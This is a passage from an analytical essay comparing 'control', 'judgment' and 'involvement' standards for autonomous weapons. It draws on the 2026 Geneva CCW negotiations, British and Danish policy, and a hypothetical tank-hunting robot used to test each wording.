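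The SIPRI and ICRC study takes this gap in knowledge as the core of the problem. Boulanin and colleagues group the remedies into three kinds:

- limits on the weapon's use, such as the type of target, the area, the duration and the scale of its effects, together with ways to deactivate it or make it fail safely;
- control of the environment, by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping them out while it operates;
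- human-machine interaction, which lets people supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

Under the legal test these measures serve, users must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in an attack and be able to limit them as IHL requires. The study calls for a combination of the three kinds of measure but doesn't specify how much of each an attack needs. The robot's map, timer and profile are limits on use. If the crew also posted soldiers on the road to turn back farmers, they would be controlling the environment. They would still not be supervising the robot, and whether the other two kinds of measure can make up for that depends on conditions in the valley.

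At a workshop that informed the study, experts disagreed about the purpose of such measures. Some expected that better technology would let users do less during an attack. Others thought that the law requires human value judgments however good the machine becomes, because no formula can weigh a dead civilian against a destroyed tank. Both groups accepted all three kinds of measure for today's weapons. People with opposing views of control can therefore restrict the same weapon in much the same way, at least until the technology improves enough for their views to require different restrictions.

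### A default that only states could relax

The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini think that no single formula can suit every weapon. They want people to keep three roles in all cases: catching the machine's errors, bearing criminal responsibility and taking the decisions over life and death. How much control this requires varies with the mission, the surroundings and the machine's abilities. They adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

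1. a person selects the target and starts the attack;
2. a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them;
3. a program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack;
4. a program selects and engages targets while a person can override it;
5. a program selects and engages targets on the basis of goals that people set beforehand.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require every weapon to operate at level 1 or 2 by default. Any level with less human control would need an international agreement for that kind of weapon and use. They would consider level 4 only for defence against objects such as incoming shells. They regard level 5 as incompatible with meaningful control, unless the area and time are so limited that the choice of target can be reliably traced to a person.

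The robot is at level 5, and its limits, a square of two kilometres for two hours, are probably too loose for the exception. A radio and a stop button would move it to level 4, which is still not enough, because it hunts tanks instead of defending anything. A "confirm" button would move it to level 3, where states might agree to allow it, but a person would then approve every target and the robot would no longer work autonomously. The scheme therefore bars almost every autonomous weapon used for attack, but only because of its default rule.

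The two authors cite Brimstone, a British missile that could search a designated area for vehicles, as evidence that attacking forces themselves hesitate over such autonomy. The version with only this mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let crews pick the target with a laser. The case supports a restriction better than a ban, since rules of engagement apply to one campaign and the missile kept its autonomous mode.

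Under this default, a weapon would also remain prohibited if states failed to agree on a rule, whereas at present it is left unregulated. This appeals to people worried about new weapons, but it is also why the states that build them are unlikely to accept the scheme.

### Control over effects

According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegation told the GGE in September 2026 that IHL requires "humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific ...", but does not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon system. The ICRC derives the requirement to control effects from existing rules, under which users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons.

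People can control a weapon's effects without controlling the weapon itself. Gunners cannot recall a shell, but they control its effects if they know where it will land and who is there. Conversely, a crew with a perfect radio link to a robot and no view of what it is aiming at can stop it at any moment but still has little control over whom it kills. Deciding every detail of an attack also does not give the crew control over its effects if the robot's software is so erratic that those details do not determine what happens.

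On this view, the robot may hunt for targets without a radio link in the empty valley but not beside the harvest road, where the crew would need a live link and a clear picture, or a different weapon. The word "necessarily" in the ICRC's statement matters because direct control is one way to limit effects, and in some places it may be the only one. The standard restricts where the robot may be used but doesn't ban it. The ICRC proposes separate rules to ban certain weapons outright.

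The ICRC said that the measures in the Geneva draft, such as limits on targets, duration and area, are all required for autonomous weapons, though their details vary. It noted that the draft set no maximum area or period. In the same debate, Canada denied that the measures were cumulative obligations, and Israel called them practical tools for use where appropriate.

Israel's objection went further, arguing that control and judgment are only possible means of complying with IHL, not rules of IHL in their own right, and that the law prescribes an outcome without requiring a human determination in each use. This is hard to reconcile with proportionality, which depends on what somebody expects the attack to do. Israel's argument that people can form that expectation during design, planning and activation is stronger, and the ICRC's own formula allows for this as long as the expectation fits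 the specific attack.

### One word, several policies

States that insist on human control may agree on little else. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria said that humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons and called for negotiations on a protocol, according to the United Nations transcript. Shortly before, Russia had told the same meeting that human control over the functioning of these weapons is an important means of ensuring compliance with IHL, but that each state should decide on the forms and methods of that control. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

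Both delegations spoke of control over the weapons themselves. Russia's version is the weakest in practice, even though control over weapons sounds more demanding than the ICRC's control over effects. It specifies who decides but not what they must decide, so a Russian commander could send the robot into the valley and count the timer as control. Other states could object that this was unwise, but not that it broke an agreed standard.

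In a 2022 working paper for the GGE, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It described the unacceptable kind by five features, which it had first listed in a 2018 paper: the weapon is lethal; no human intervenes in it or controls it at any point in its task; nobody can terminate it once it has started; it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets; and it learns by itself, so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but remain under human control, which for China includes people being able to suspend them at any time.

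If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, almost no weapon qualifies, and few armies would want one that did. The robot is not unacceptable, because it attacks only tanks and does not learn, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China's idea of control is stricter than the ICRC's, but its prohibition is so narrow that a weapon can lack this control and still not be banned. China can therefore look like one of the strictest states in the debate or one of the most permissive, depending on whether someone quotes only the sentence about suspending weapons or only the five features.

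In the final week of the Geneva talks, Israel preferred "control and human judgment" to the older phrase "human judgment and control", which it thought suggested continuous human control over a running system when read as a single concept. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it might suggest a machine controlling itself. Its delegate said that people set the area, the duration and the target profile, and that "there is no other actor who would do these things". The Chair later presented the adopted elements as requiring control and human judgment, in Israel's order.

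A text that includes both "judgment" and "control" at least reflects how the two are related. Article 36 had described control as the mechanism that carries human judgment into the working of a technology. People use judgment to decide what the weapon should and should not attack, and control to make it behave accordingly. If a standard mentions only judgment, other rules must ensure that the weapon behaves as people decided.

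### Roff's comparison

Roff's view that "control" and the American "judgment" amount to the same thing dates from a paper she wrote for CCW delegates in December 2016. In her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she recalls two reasons for it. First, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual says that the duties of distinction and proportionality bind persons, not weapons, and advocates of meaningful control start from the same premise. Second, American doctrine already has a notion of control that does not involve steering anything. "Positive control" ensures that forces carry out authoritative instructions, and "negative control" prevents unauthorised use.

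Roff treated "judgment" and "control" as equivalent and read both as restrictive. According to Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), which announced the paper, she argued that if the law requires people to make the decisions on distinction, proportionality and precautions, serious limits on autonomous weapons follow. She also thought systems that can learn were unacceptable, because commanders could not know their likely effects. The American directive does not ban such systems and relies on new tests when software changes, so the Pentagon does not read "judgment" quite as Roff did.

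Her conclusion holds up well for the middle of the range. Predictable technology corresponds to the directive's testing requirements, accurate information to its rules on interfaces and training, and accountability to the chain of command. Horowitz and Scharre drew on the directive's list of requirements to explain what makes a weapon controllable. Horowitz later presented the Pentagon's 2023 revision of the directive, so he contributed both to one of the main accounts of meaningful control and to the official defence of "judgment".

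The conclusion is weaker for those who use "control" in its most demanding sense. Roff writes that nobody in the debate ever required "absolute physical control" of a weapon, which is true of her own work with Moyes and of Article 36's original conditions. But ICRAC required a means of aborting every attack, which gives a person some physical control over the weapon, though not absolute control. No plausible reading of the American phrase requires a means of aborting attacks for all weapons.

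The two standards also differ as their least demanding users interpret them. Good faith and care satisfy the weakest version of "judgment" even if the robot strays from its square, but a commander whose robot strays has not controlled it. Pakistan's delegate drew this distinction in September, saying that "care is a standard of conduct", whereas capacity is an ability to act. In practice, the difference affects blame more than procurement, since neither standard would let an army keep a robot that it knew strayed.

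### The strict and the lenient reading

On the strict reading, people must be in control during the attack. ICRAC states this most clearly, in conditions reported by Horowitz and Scharre. Under these conditions, a commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to any change since the planning. There must also be enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target and the likely harm, and a quick way to halt the attack. Human Rights Watch (2025) told the GGE that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because a commander must weigh civilian harm in a setting that changes quickly. It added that the value of a kill switch depends on how long the operator has to use it.

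This reading bars the robot even if the valley is empty. Adding a radio would not be enough to make it permissible. The crew would also have to see what the robot saw and have time to think about each target before it fired, which would amount to approving each target. Read strictly, "control" comes close to excluding autonomous weapons as a class, but only if "the time of attack" means the moment when force lands. If the attack begins at activation, as Boulanin and colleagues hold, then a crew that sets the limits, switches the robot on and drives away has exercised its control at the time of attack.

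Under the lenient reading, people must set the weapon's limits beforehand, the weapon must reliably keep to them, and its users must know enough to expect its effects to be lawful. Horowitz and Scharre's three components support this reading, as does Israel's view that people can exercise control entirely through measures taken before use. Russia would leave each state free to adopt it. The robot satisfies this reading even without a radio. The reading sets no maximum area or period, although a commander will find it harder to know enough about a province than about a valley.

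Strict judgment requires everything that lenient control does: an informed decision, a tested weapon, trained operators and limits that the weapon keeps to. It also requires recent information and, where feasible, monitoring and a stop command. Under lenient control, the robot's crew could leave a working radio at the depot. A treaty that replaced "judgment", strictly read, with "control", leniently read, would therefore loosen the rules on autonomous weapons, although it would appear to tighten them.

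## Human involvement: the British and Danish wording

"Involvement" sounds like the least demanding of the three words, because a driver who brings missiles to the front is involved in an attack even if he decides nothing about it. But the British government maintains that the right kind of involvement gives people meaningful control over their weapons. Whether it does depends on whom the government counts as involved and what it expects them to do.

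### A pledge that cost almost nothing

For several years British policy used an unusual definition of autonomy. The UK Ministry of Defence's manual on unmanned aircraft, *JDP 0-30.2*, defines an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing among courses of action without depending on human oversight. A system that follows fixed rules in response to its sensors is only "automated". The tank-hunting robot would probably be automated, since it compares readings with a profile and fires when they match.

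The ministry said in the same manual that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. It added that such systems were not yet in existence and were "not likely to be for many years, if at all". Britain had therefore given up only weapons that nobody could yet build, and it was still free to buy the robot.

Article 36's *Lords AI committee* reports that in 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI called the definition "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world and wanted it changed within eight months. Article 36 itself thought the definition belonged to science fiction. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), the group credited the ministry with "some welcome flexibility" in a newer paper, and the ministry later withdrew the manual. But the UK Ministry of Defence (2021) still promised in a letter that no British weapon would be capable of attacking targets without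 human control.

### From control to involvement

The ministry's current wording appears in its policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People could supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting its operating limits. The ministry gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person could react. According to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2022), the ministry's outside advisers discussed the "subtle change of focus" that the new phrase brought. The ministry still treated the 2022 principles as its policy in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

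The old pledge now has a new meaning. The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* defines a "fully autonomous" weapon as one that operates without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. This is an improvement because the pledge now covers machines that engineers can build, but the pledge is also nearly circular. Unless someone else decides what is appropriate, the ministry can break the pledge only by fielding a weapon with less human involvement than it considers appropriate. Moyes (2022), in *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, welcomed the recognition that there is a line to draw but complained that the policy lacked detail.

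In December 2023, a second Lords committee, on AI in weapons, asked the government to adopt a plainer test, under which a weapon is fully autonomous if, once activated, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from its operator. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), ministers declined to adopt any definition because they feared that others would use one as the starting point for a ban. They also objected that such a ban could cover a system for its potential to act autonomously, even if its users never let it do so.

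In September 2026 Britain nevertheless joined the Geneva consensus on a characterization that depends on what a system "is capable of" doing. At a preparatory meeting the following week, its delegation "warmly" welcomed the report, according to the United Nations transcript. Because the characterization prohibits nothing by itself, Britain's support suggests that the government had objected less to describing these weapons than to banning them.

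### Who counts as involved

The government's 2024 reply to the Lords also contains its fullest definition of human involvement, which occurs wherever "authorised, suitably qualified and experienced people exercise judgement" to influence, direct or limit a system's behaviour and effects. These people may work far from the unit that uses the weapon. In a 2023 statement to the GGE, the United Kingdom traced the stages of involvement from concept through development, legal assessment and acceptance into service to the decision to deploy the weapon under rules of engagement. The 2024 reply adds setting parameters, monitoring performance and investigating after an attack.

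Many people would therefore be involved in the robot's attack. Engineers chose the heat signature that stands for a tank, and testers drove tractors past the sensor. Lawyers reviewed the weapon, staff officers wrote the rules of engagement, and the crew drew the square on the map. Including all of them makes sense because, if the heat signature also matches tractors, the crew can't correct it and may not know, whereas the engineers and testers can find and fix the fault.

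How much each person must do depends on the context. The government suggested that a fight at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban area would.

Care taken in the early stages could be used to excuse neglect in later ones. Article 36 told a defence minister that the British view of control might "disproportionally focus on the early stages" of research and development. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) had already criticised as too permissive the Dutch position that commanders exert meaningful control while planning an attack. Involvement at the last stage comes too late to control the attack, though an inquiry into a burned-out tractor may improve the next profile.

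In its submission to the Secretary-General, the United Kingdom denied that its approach shifts command accountability to developers. Under this approach, developers must build to a specification that lets users rely on the weapon, and its operators and commanders are accountable for what it does once deployed. This addresses accountability better than control, since a commander can be accountable for a weapon he had little power to direct. The government also insisted that involvement "must result in meaningful human control", so involvement in the early stages cannot be enough if the people who launch the weapon have no control over it.

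### Rules about how a weapon works

The ministry turned this policy into working instructions in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It did not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, reasoning that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. The ministry thought some concepts might prove impossible to deliver safely and ethically, but that it was "much more likely" that a team could make a concept comply by changing the system or the arrangements around it. British officials thus expect the standard to change weapons and only rarely to bar them.

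Some of the instructions are compulsory. For each agreed context of use, someone must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible, and must review this if the context changes. Project teams must have measures to limit the system's behaviour by place, time or function. A target profile confined to tanks might count as a functional limit, so this rule alone might not exclude a robot that roams without limits on place or time. A stricter footnote requires involvement to achieve "meaningful human control over the operation and effects of the autonomous system", which nobody has over a machine that may strike anywhere in a country at any time. However, the ministry admits that in many respects the instructions describe an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

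### Denmark and Britain in September 2026

Denmark based its "involvement" wording on the law. According to the United Nations transcript of the September talks, its delegation said that IHL contains no explicit rule to ensure human judgment and control, but that using an autonomous weapon "always requires some form of human involvement" to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. The delegation said the right level of involvement depends heavily on context and need not mean constant direct control. It could be flexible about the term if the text reflected this.

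Denmark's argument supports a stronger conclusion than Denmark drew. Weighing proportionality means exercising judgment. If the law always requires a person to do this, it requires more than the driver's kind of involvement.

Denmark welcomed the deletion of a limit on the number of engagements, which Norway and Nigeria wanted to restore. But Ireland proposed that people should remain able to give effect to their judgment while the system operates, and Denmark found this "particularly promising". A government that uses "involvement", the loosest of the three words, may therefore be open to one of the stricter rules.

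In that debate, Britain supported the change to "control and human judgment" and did not press for its own term, "involvement". Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human. The British delegation replied that human mechanisms of control are only part of the controls that compliance with IHL may require, and that the critical thing is to maintain human judgment in applying the law. It kept the life-cycle idea, warning that a narrow focus on one point in a weapon's life could miss other forms of governance.

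### When involvement is only nominal

The Chair's draft allowed human beings to exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh and Nigeria feared that this would leave people with too small a role. Bangladesh said that the wording should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". Nigeria did not want it to permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement", and asked for control sufficient to enable informed judgment. Both used "involvement" for the role people might still have without real control, though neither was criticizing British policy.

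The British government scientists Boardman and McNeish describe "nominal human control" as including people mainly to satisfy a policy or to absorb blame, when those people lack the time, understanding or power to affect the system in an informed way. Their paper, *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, is research and not official policy. They accept that control in advance, rather than real-time supervision, may be the only feasible kind when an enemy jams communications, an attack comes too fast, or there are too many machines to watch. Planners must then think through the moral and legal contingencies before the system is used.

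Britain spoke before Nigeria, but its argument that "measures of control" give effect to people's legal judgments bears on this worry. These measures apply to the weapon itself and to how and in what environment it is used. Japan supported the idea. In the robot's case, the crew judges that only tanks will enter the valley before dark, and the map and timer limit the robot to the place and period covered by that judgment.

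This is a good answer where somebody has made the judgment. A timer that a factory sets to two hours for every robot, regardless of the valley, does not reflect anyone's judgment about this attack. It is the procedural involvement that Bangladesh had in mind. The British argument excludes such cases, but only because it uses judgment and control to define what involvement must achieve.

### How the three words are related

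In ordinary English, anyone who exercises judgment or control over an attack is involved in it, but someone can be involved without exercising either, as the example of the driver shows. A rule that required only some human involvement in each attack would therefore allow every weapon and every attack that a judgment rule or a control rule allowed, as well as some attacks that neither allowed.

Suppose an operator must approve every target by pressing "confirm" on a screen that shows a new set of coordinates every few seconds, with no picture or description of what is there. He is plainly involved in each attack, and he has limited control because he could refuse. But he has no grounds for refusing one target and accepting another, so he exercises no real judgment. Boardman and McNeish use six dimensions of control from earlier NATO research. The operator does well on two of them, freedom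 of choice and the ability to affect the system. He does badly on the time to decide and on understanding the situation. Nothing on the screen helps him with the other two, understanding the system and predicting its behaviour.

The government's 2024 definition requires qualified people to exercise judgment, so this operator would not count as involved. The official British meaning of "involvement" is therefore narrower than the ordinary one, but the definition does not specify what the judgment must be about.

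Even in the British sense, human involvement in a weapon's life cycle does not entail judgment or control over an attack. An engineer who fixed the robot's target profile six years ago meets the British definition, because she was qualified and authorised, she used her judgment, and her decision still limits what the robot will attack. But she judged what a tank looks like to a heat camera, and could not judge whether to fire at a particular tank beside a clinic in a war that had not begun. She also controls only part of the weapon's behaviour, not the attack or its effects.

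The life-cycle requirement can also go beyond judgment over an attack. Suppose a front-line workshop gives the robot new recognition software that nobody has tested. A commander who watches the valley all day might still judge the attack with care, but the human involvement that Britain expects during testing would be missing. The Pentagon's directive requires testing as well, so Britain and the United States do not differ on this point.

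### The least and the most that the phrase can require

On its most lenient reading, the involvement standard is met if people take some part that their own government considers appropriate and the weapon's use complies with IHL. Most of that involvement may come from designers, testers and lawyers, and the commander may do no more than order the launch. Denmark's "some form of human involvement" allows this reading. The reading bars only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, which IHL already bars. The robot could search a province for a month if its users expected every attack to be lawful.

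On the strict reading, qualified people must exercise judgment at every stage that affects the attack, including the decision to launch. Their work must amount to meaningful control over the weapon's operation and effects, and someone must record how for each context of use. This reading bars a robot that nobody can confine or predict, but not the robot in the valley merely for lacking a radio, because the 2022 policy accepts limits set in advance as an alternative to live supervision. In a town, where a two-hour-old assessment may be worthless, it could require a person to watch the robot and be able to stop it, much as the strict reading of "judgment" does where a radio would work.

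## Does control require the power to stop a weapon after launch?

The crew of the robot in the valley has only indirect control over it, through limits that people set beforehand. Direct control means acting on the weapon while it operates, for example by sending a stop command. By 2026 almost all the delegations in Geneva accepted that nobody has to exercise direct control the whole time, but they disagreed over whether somebody must be able to exercise it at all. In the last week of the talks, the disagreement centred on one clause that Ireland wanted in the paragraph on control.

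### How the wording changed

Human Rights Watch noted in May 2025 that, since March, delegations had faced the question of whether direct control is necessary. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS left the question open. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law, so the kind of control could vary with the situation. Sweden and Belgium later reminded the group that this phrase was already a concession by states that had wanted "meaningful human control".

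Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the Chair had moved the phrase from the part of the draft that restated existing law to the part on obligations specific to LAWS. A government could read the move as a sign that human control is a new duty on top of IHL. The United States and Türkiye rejected any such duty. Both denied that human control is a rule of customary law, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September. Türkiye explained that a customary rule requires consistent state practice and a belief among states that the law obliges them to follow it, and it thought neither had developed far enough.

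By the summer of 2026, the Chair had dropped "context-appropriate". A separate paragraph now listed factors that affect how people exercise control, such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Another sentence clarified that the requirement did not imply "constant direct human control".

Shortly before the final session, the Chair suggested two more changes as a package. The first would reverse the order to "control and human judgment", because some delegations found "human" directly before "control" ambiguous. To balance this, the second would add a sentence saying that humans exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that the weapon's use will comply with IHL.

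Egypt feared that the new order of the paragraphs would let a system comply based on its technical controls alone, with human judgment as an afterthought. Germany also preferred the old order, but said that the paragraphs' content mattered more. Germany's view seems right, since an army could buy the same weapons under either order.

The added sentence was more important, and delegations objected to it for opposite reasons. New Zealand worried that a state could satisfy it simply by finding, before the attack, that the use would be lawful, and Norway read it the same way. The United States and Israel thought it was too strict because, in their view, the law does not require a specific finding of legality for each use. Ireland meant its clause to replace this sentence.

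### Ireland's argument

Ireland accepted the reversed order and wanted to restore the assurance about constant direct control. In return, people would have to retain the judgment needed to determine that the weapon's effects would comply with IHL in the circumstances of its use. Whatever form their control took, they would also need the "capacity to give effect to that judgment" and would have to keep it "throughout the operation of the system".

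Ireland's reasoning has four steps:

1. IHL requires people to judge the effects of an attack in the circumstances in which they use the weapon.
2. A judgment is empty if the people who make it cannot give effect to it.
3. Circumstances change while a weapon operates, so a judgment from before activation becomes less reliable the longer the weapon runs.
4. People must therefore keep the capacity to act on their judgment for as long as the weapon runs.

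There was wide agreement that people must make judgments about attacks and that those judgments must have some effect. The United States itself proposed that humans give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control. Switzerland said that a prior assessment is not enough and that forces must also carry out the technical and operational measures the assessment calls for.

These points alone do not show that anyone needs a stop command, because people can put a judgment into effect before launch. The robot's crew judges that the valley will contain only tanks until four o'clock, and the map and timer keep the robot within that place and time.

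The argument therefore depends on what happens when circumstances change. Suppose the two armies agree a ceasefire at three o'clock. The crew would now judge that the robot must not fire, but they set the map and timer based on their judgment at two. Ireland described a widening gap between human judgment and the application of force. Its clause was meant to prevent "a single pre-activation determination standing in for human judgment indefinitely". Austria also rejected any wording that implied a single authorisation would be enough, because people may have to judge a situation and adjust their control repeatedly.

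This argument is strong for a weapon that searches for a month but weak for one that searches for ten seconds. The word "indefinitely" suggests that Ireland was thinking mainly of long searches, but the phrase "throughout the operation of the system" also covers short ones. Ireland also said that existing state practice meets its standard. That is doubtful if the standard requires the ability to recall a weapon, because gunners cannot recall the heat-seeking artillery shells that Article 36 described in 2013.

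### Objections and replies

Singapore replied that afternoon, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. It thought the clause implied constant human control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy. It also called the clause impossible to put into practice, citing air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully.

The first objection is mistaken because being able to stop a machine is different from operating it. For example, a train passenger can pull the emergency brake but isn't driving the train. The second objection is more persuasive, although a crew that cannot stop a particular interception may still be able to switch off the whole system before the next one.

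Finland objected that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can stop or redirect an attack. No missile could meet the Irish standard in its last second of flight. Finland added that an autonomous weapon's own software may still be able to abort an attack when people no longer can. It wanted to delete the words "throughout the operation of the system" if the group used Ireland's text. Germany otherwise liked the proposal but had suggested the same cut because the words might contradict the assurance about constant direct control.

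Finland is right that "throughout" cannot apply literally to the final seconds, but designers can choose when a weapon passes the point of no return. The robot has no radio, so its crew can no longer stop it once they drive off, which may be two hours before it launches its missile. With a radio, they could stop it until launch. A rule could require the point of no return to come late without requiring that people be able to stop the weapon right up to impact.

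An automatic abort helps only in situations that somebody foresaw. Engineers could program the robot to hold its fire when it detects people on foot near a tank, but that would not make it stop for the ceasefire. Czechia, which opposed any new legal standard, also said that indirect control must not permit the transfer of legal judgment to another autonomous system. An abort function can therefore carry out only judgments that people have already made.

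Israel had "serious concerns" about the Irish text and thought that people can exercise control through measures they take before use. In its own version, people would exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that the use complies with IHL. This would only restate the law, so it would exclude no weapon that the law allows. Israel is right that control can be exercised before use if the commander's forecast holds for the weapon's whole run, but this does not help a commander whose forecast fails partway through.

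Norway replied that a determination before activation can be enough but is not always, because the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires reassessment as circumstances change. It proposed adding to Ireland's clause the words "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". It also told Singapore that the clause did not mean constant direct control. If the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply it to the system then.

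This deals with the air-defence example, as long as the law does not require a new judgment in the few seconds an interception takes. It is harder to apply to the robot. The crew cannot add a radio to it after the ceasefire, so they have to decide beforehand whether a reassessment is likely to be needed. Norway did not specify how likely that need must be.

Article 57 does not clearly answer this question, because its duty to cancel or suspend an attack arises only once it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. A defender of the robot could argue that the duty never arises for a crew that has driven away, since nothing becomes apparent to them. Taken alone, this argument would reward armies for not looking, but the duties to take constant care and to do everything feasible to verify targets count against it. The word "feasible" also limits what forces must do, and the United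 States wanted it attached to any measure for intervening in a weapon's operation. The most defensible reading of existing law is that forces must keep some means of intervention where it is practicable and changes are likely, but not in every attack.

Pakistan thought the two camps were closer than they believed, since both the American and the Irish texts had people giving effect to their judgments, and that they differed over what this requires. If careful conduct is enough, a commander who acted diligently has met the requirement whatever the weapon could do. Pakistan therefore wanted capacity as well as care. A duty of care mainly concerns how soldiers use their weapons, but capacity depends partly on how engineers built them, so requiring it can exclude a design even when everyone behaves well.

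### Which wording could bar a weapon

The proposals would have treated the robot without a radio differently:

| Wording | Result for the robot |
|---|---|
| Ireland's clause, if "capacity" means direct control | Barred everywhere unless it gets a radio link and a stop command |
| Ireland's clause, if limits set beforehand can provide the "capacity" | Allowed while the crew's judgment remains reliable |
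| Norway's version | Allowed where the law is unlikely to call for a reassessment during the two hours |
| The US measure on intervening "to the extent feasible" | Allowed without a link where none is feasible, if the other measures are in place |
| The Chair's sentence on determining compliance | Allowed if the crew determines beforehand that the effects will be lawful |
| Israel's version | Allowed wherever IHL allows it |

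Only the strict reading of Ireland's clause bars the robot. In explaining the clause, Ireland accepted indirect control and denied that it wanted constant direct control, which favours the milder reading. The ICRC also counted Ireland among the states that agreed IHL does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon. Still, Finland feared that others would interpret the clause as requiring an operator who can intervene at any point, and the clause's wording allows that interpretation.

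Designers could satisfy even the strict reading by fitting a radio and making the robot shut down whenever it loses the signal. China told the group that some small autonomous weapons already deactivate automatically after losing their connection. But such a robot would be of little use against an enemy that jams radios, and jamming is one of the main reasons to want an autonomous weapon. Türkiye, for example, wanted systems to retain enough autonomy to complete their missions when communications are degraded.

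Ireland tied the capacity to "judgment" and required it regardless of how people exercise control. The strictness of the week's most demanding proposal therefore did not depend on the word "control". A government could write the same requirement into a standard of judgment or involvement.

### What the group adopted

On 3 September the Chair circulated a revised draft that renumbered the paragraph on control from 36 to 35. According to that day's transcript (United Nations, 2026), he said the paragraph reflected the previous evening's discussions and that some delegations still had concerns. He had also aligned it with the preceding paragraph, which now used language from the CCW's preamble. The United States had proposed using the preamble's reference to international law "applicable in armed conflict" to keep the requirement from drawing on other bodies of law.

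Delegations settled the remaining points in informal meetings and adopted the report on 4 September. They had not yet published the text when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement.

According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair told a preparatory meeting the following week that the adopted elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. The elements also specify how people exercise this control and judgment, and list relevant measures. The requirement includes both contested words, "control" and "judgment", in the order that Israel and the United States preferred.

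His account mentions no general power to stop a weapon after launch, and it is too brief to show whether any of Ireland's wording survived. But the group worked by consensus, so Israel, Singapore and Finland could each have blocked a text they found unacceptable. If the capacity clause survived, it was probably in a form they could read as allowing control in advance. The adopted paragraph is therefore poor evidence that every weapon must be stoppable after launch.

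### The list of measures

More concrete limits were in the measures that accompany the paragraph. The December draft had five:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of legal obligations;
- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- timely deactivation, a mechanism for self-destruction or self-deactivation, or both;
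- a defined perimeter, and a restriction to military objects.

The last of these was dropped from the draft before September. United Nations records show that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, regretted its removal. Removing the perimeter changed little, because the draft still listed geographical scope among the possible limits. Removing the restriction on targets mattered more, because no other measure limited these weapons to a particular class of target.

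The Chair then deleted the reference to the number of engagements, saying there was no consensus on it and "scale of operation" already covered the idea. Türkiye welcomed the deletion, arguing that no commander can usefully set such a number in advance for several platforms working together. Czechia pointed out that a defensive system may have to engage many incoming threats in a very short time. Italy thought a limit might even lead to a proliferation of systems, presumably because an army could send ten weapons with one shot each instead of one weapon with ten.

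Egypt, by contrast, called the limit one of the few quantifiable and verifiable safeguards in the text, and Ireland valued it as one of the few concrete constraints on how long a judgment must last. A number is a bad measure of lawfulness, because one strike on a full bus is worse than twenty on tanks, but it is a good prompt for a person to look again. Norway's idea of a limit before reauthorisation would have kept that benefit while letting a commander defending against a mass attack set a high number.

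The draft still included limits on target types, duration and area on 1 September, and the Chair did not announce their removal two days later. China wanted to keep only the limit on target types because it found the references to scale, duration and area too restrictive. The draft gave no figures for any of these limits, so a commander could satisfy a duty to limit duration with a timer set to two hours or two months, as long as the effects remained lawful.

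The measure closest to Ireland's clause, as worded by September, called for LAWS that people can deactivate or neutralise in a timely manner. India objected that a weapon's design may not always allow this, and noted that people might redirect a weapon instead. China preferred that developers build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". The United States objected to "timely" because IHL sets no abstract time limit on a weapon's operation. Italy wanted to keep the measure as additional protection and spoke of automatic as well as manual deactivation.

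Automatic deactivation has a precedent in the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine contact mines, which banned unanchored mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. States thus accepted that a weapon may run without direct control for a short time if it then disarms itself. The robot's timer works on the same principle, although its limit is twice as long. This measure bars the robot if the measure is a duty and only a command from a person counts as timely deactivation, but not if automatic shutdown also counts.

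### Duties or examples?

In the December text the measures were recommendations: states "should" ensure human judgement and control through them, "inter alia". In the September text, the Chair deliberately avoided both "must" and "should" and wrote only that the measures "include inter alia" those listed. Norway called this "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Egypt disliked it, saying that without a named subject and a verb of obligation, the measures would read as a list of options.

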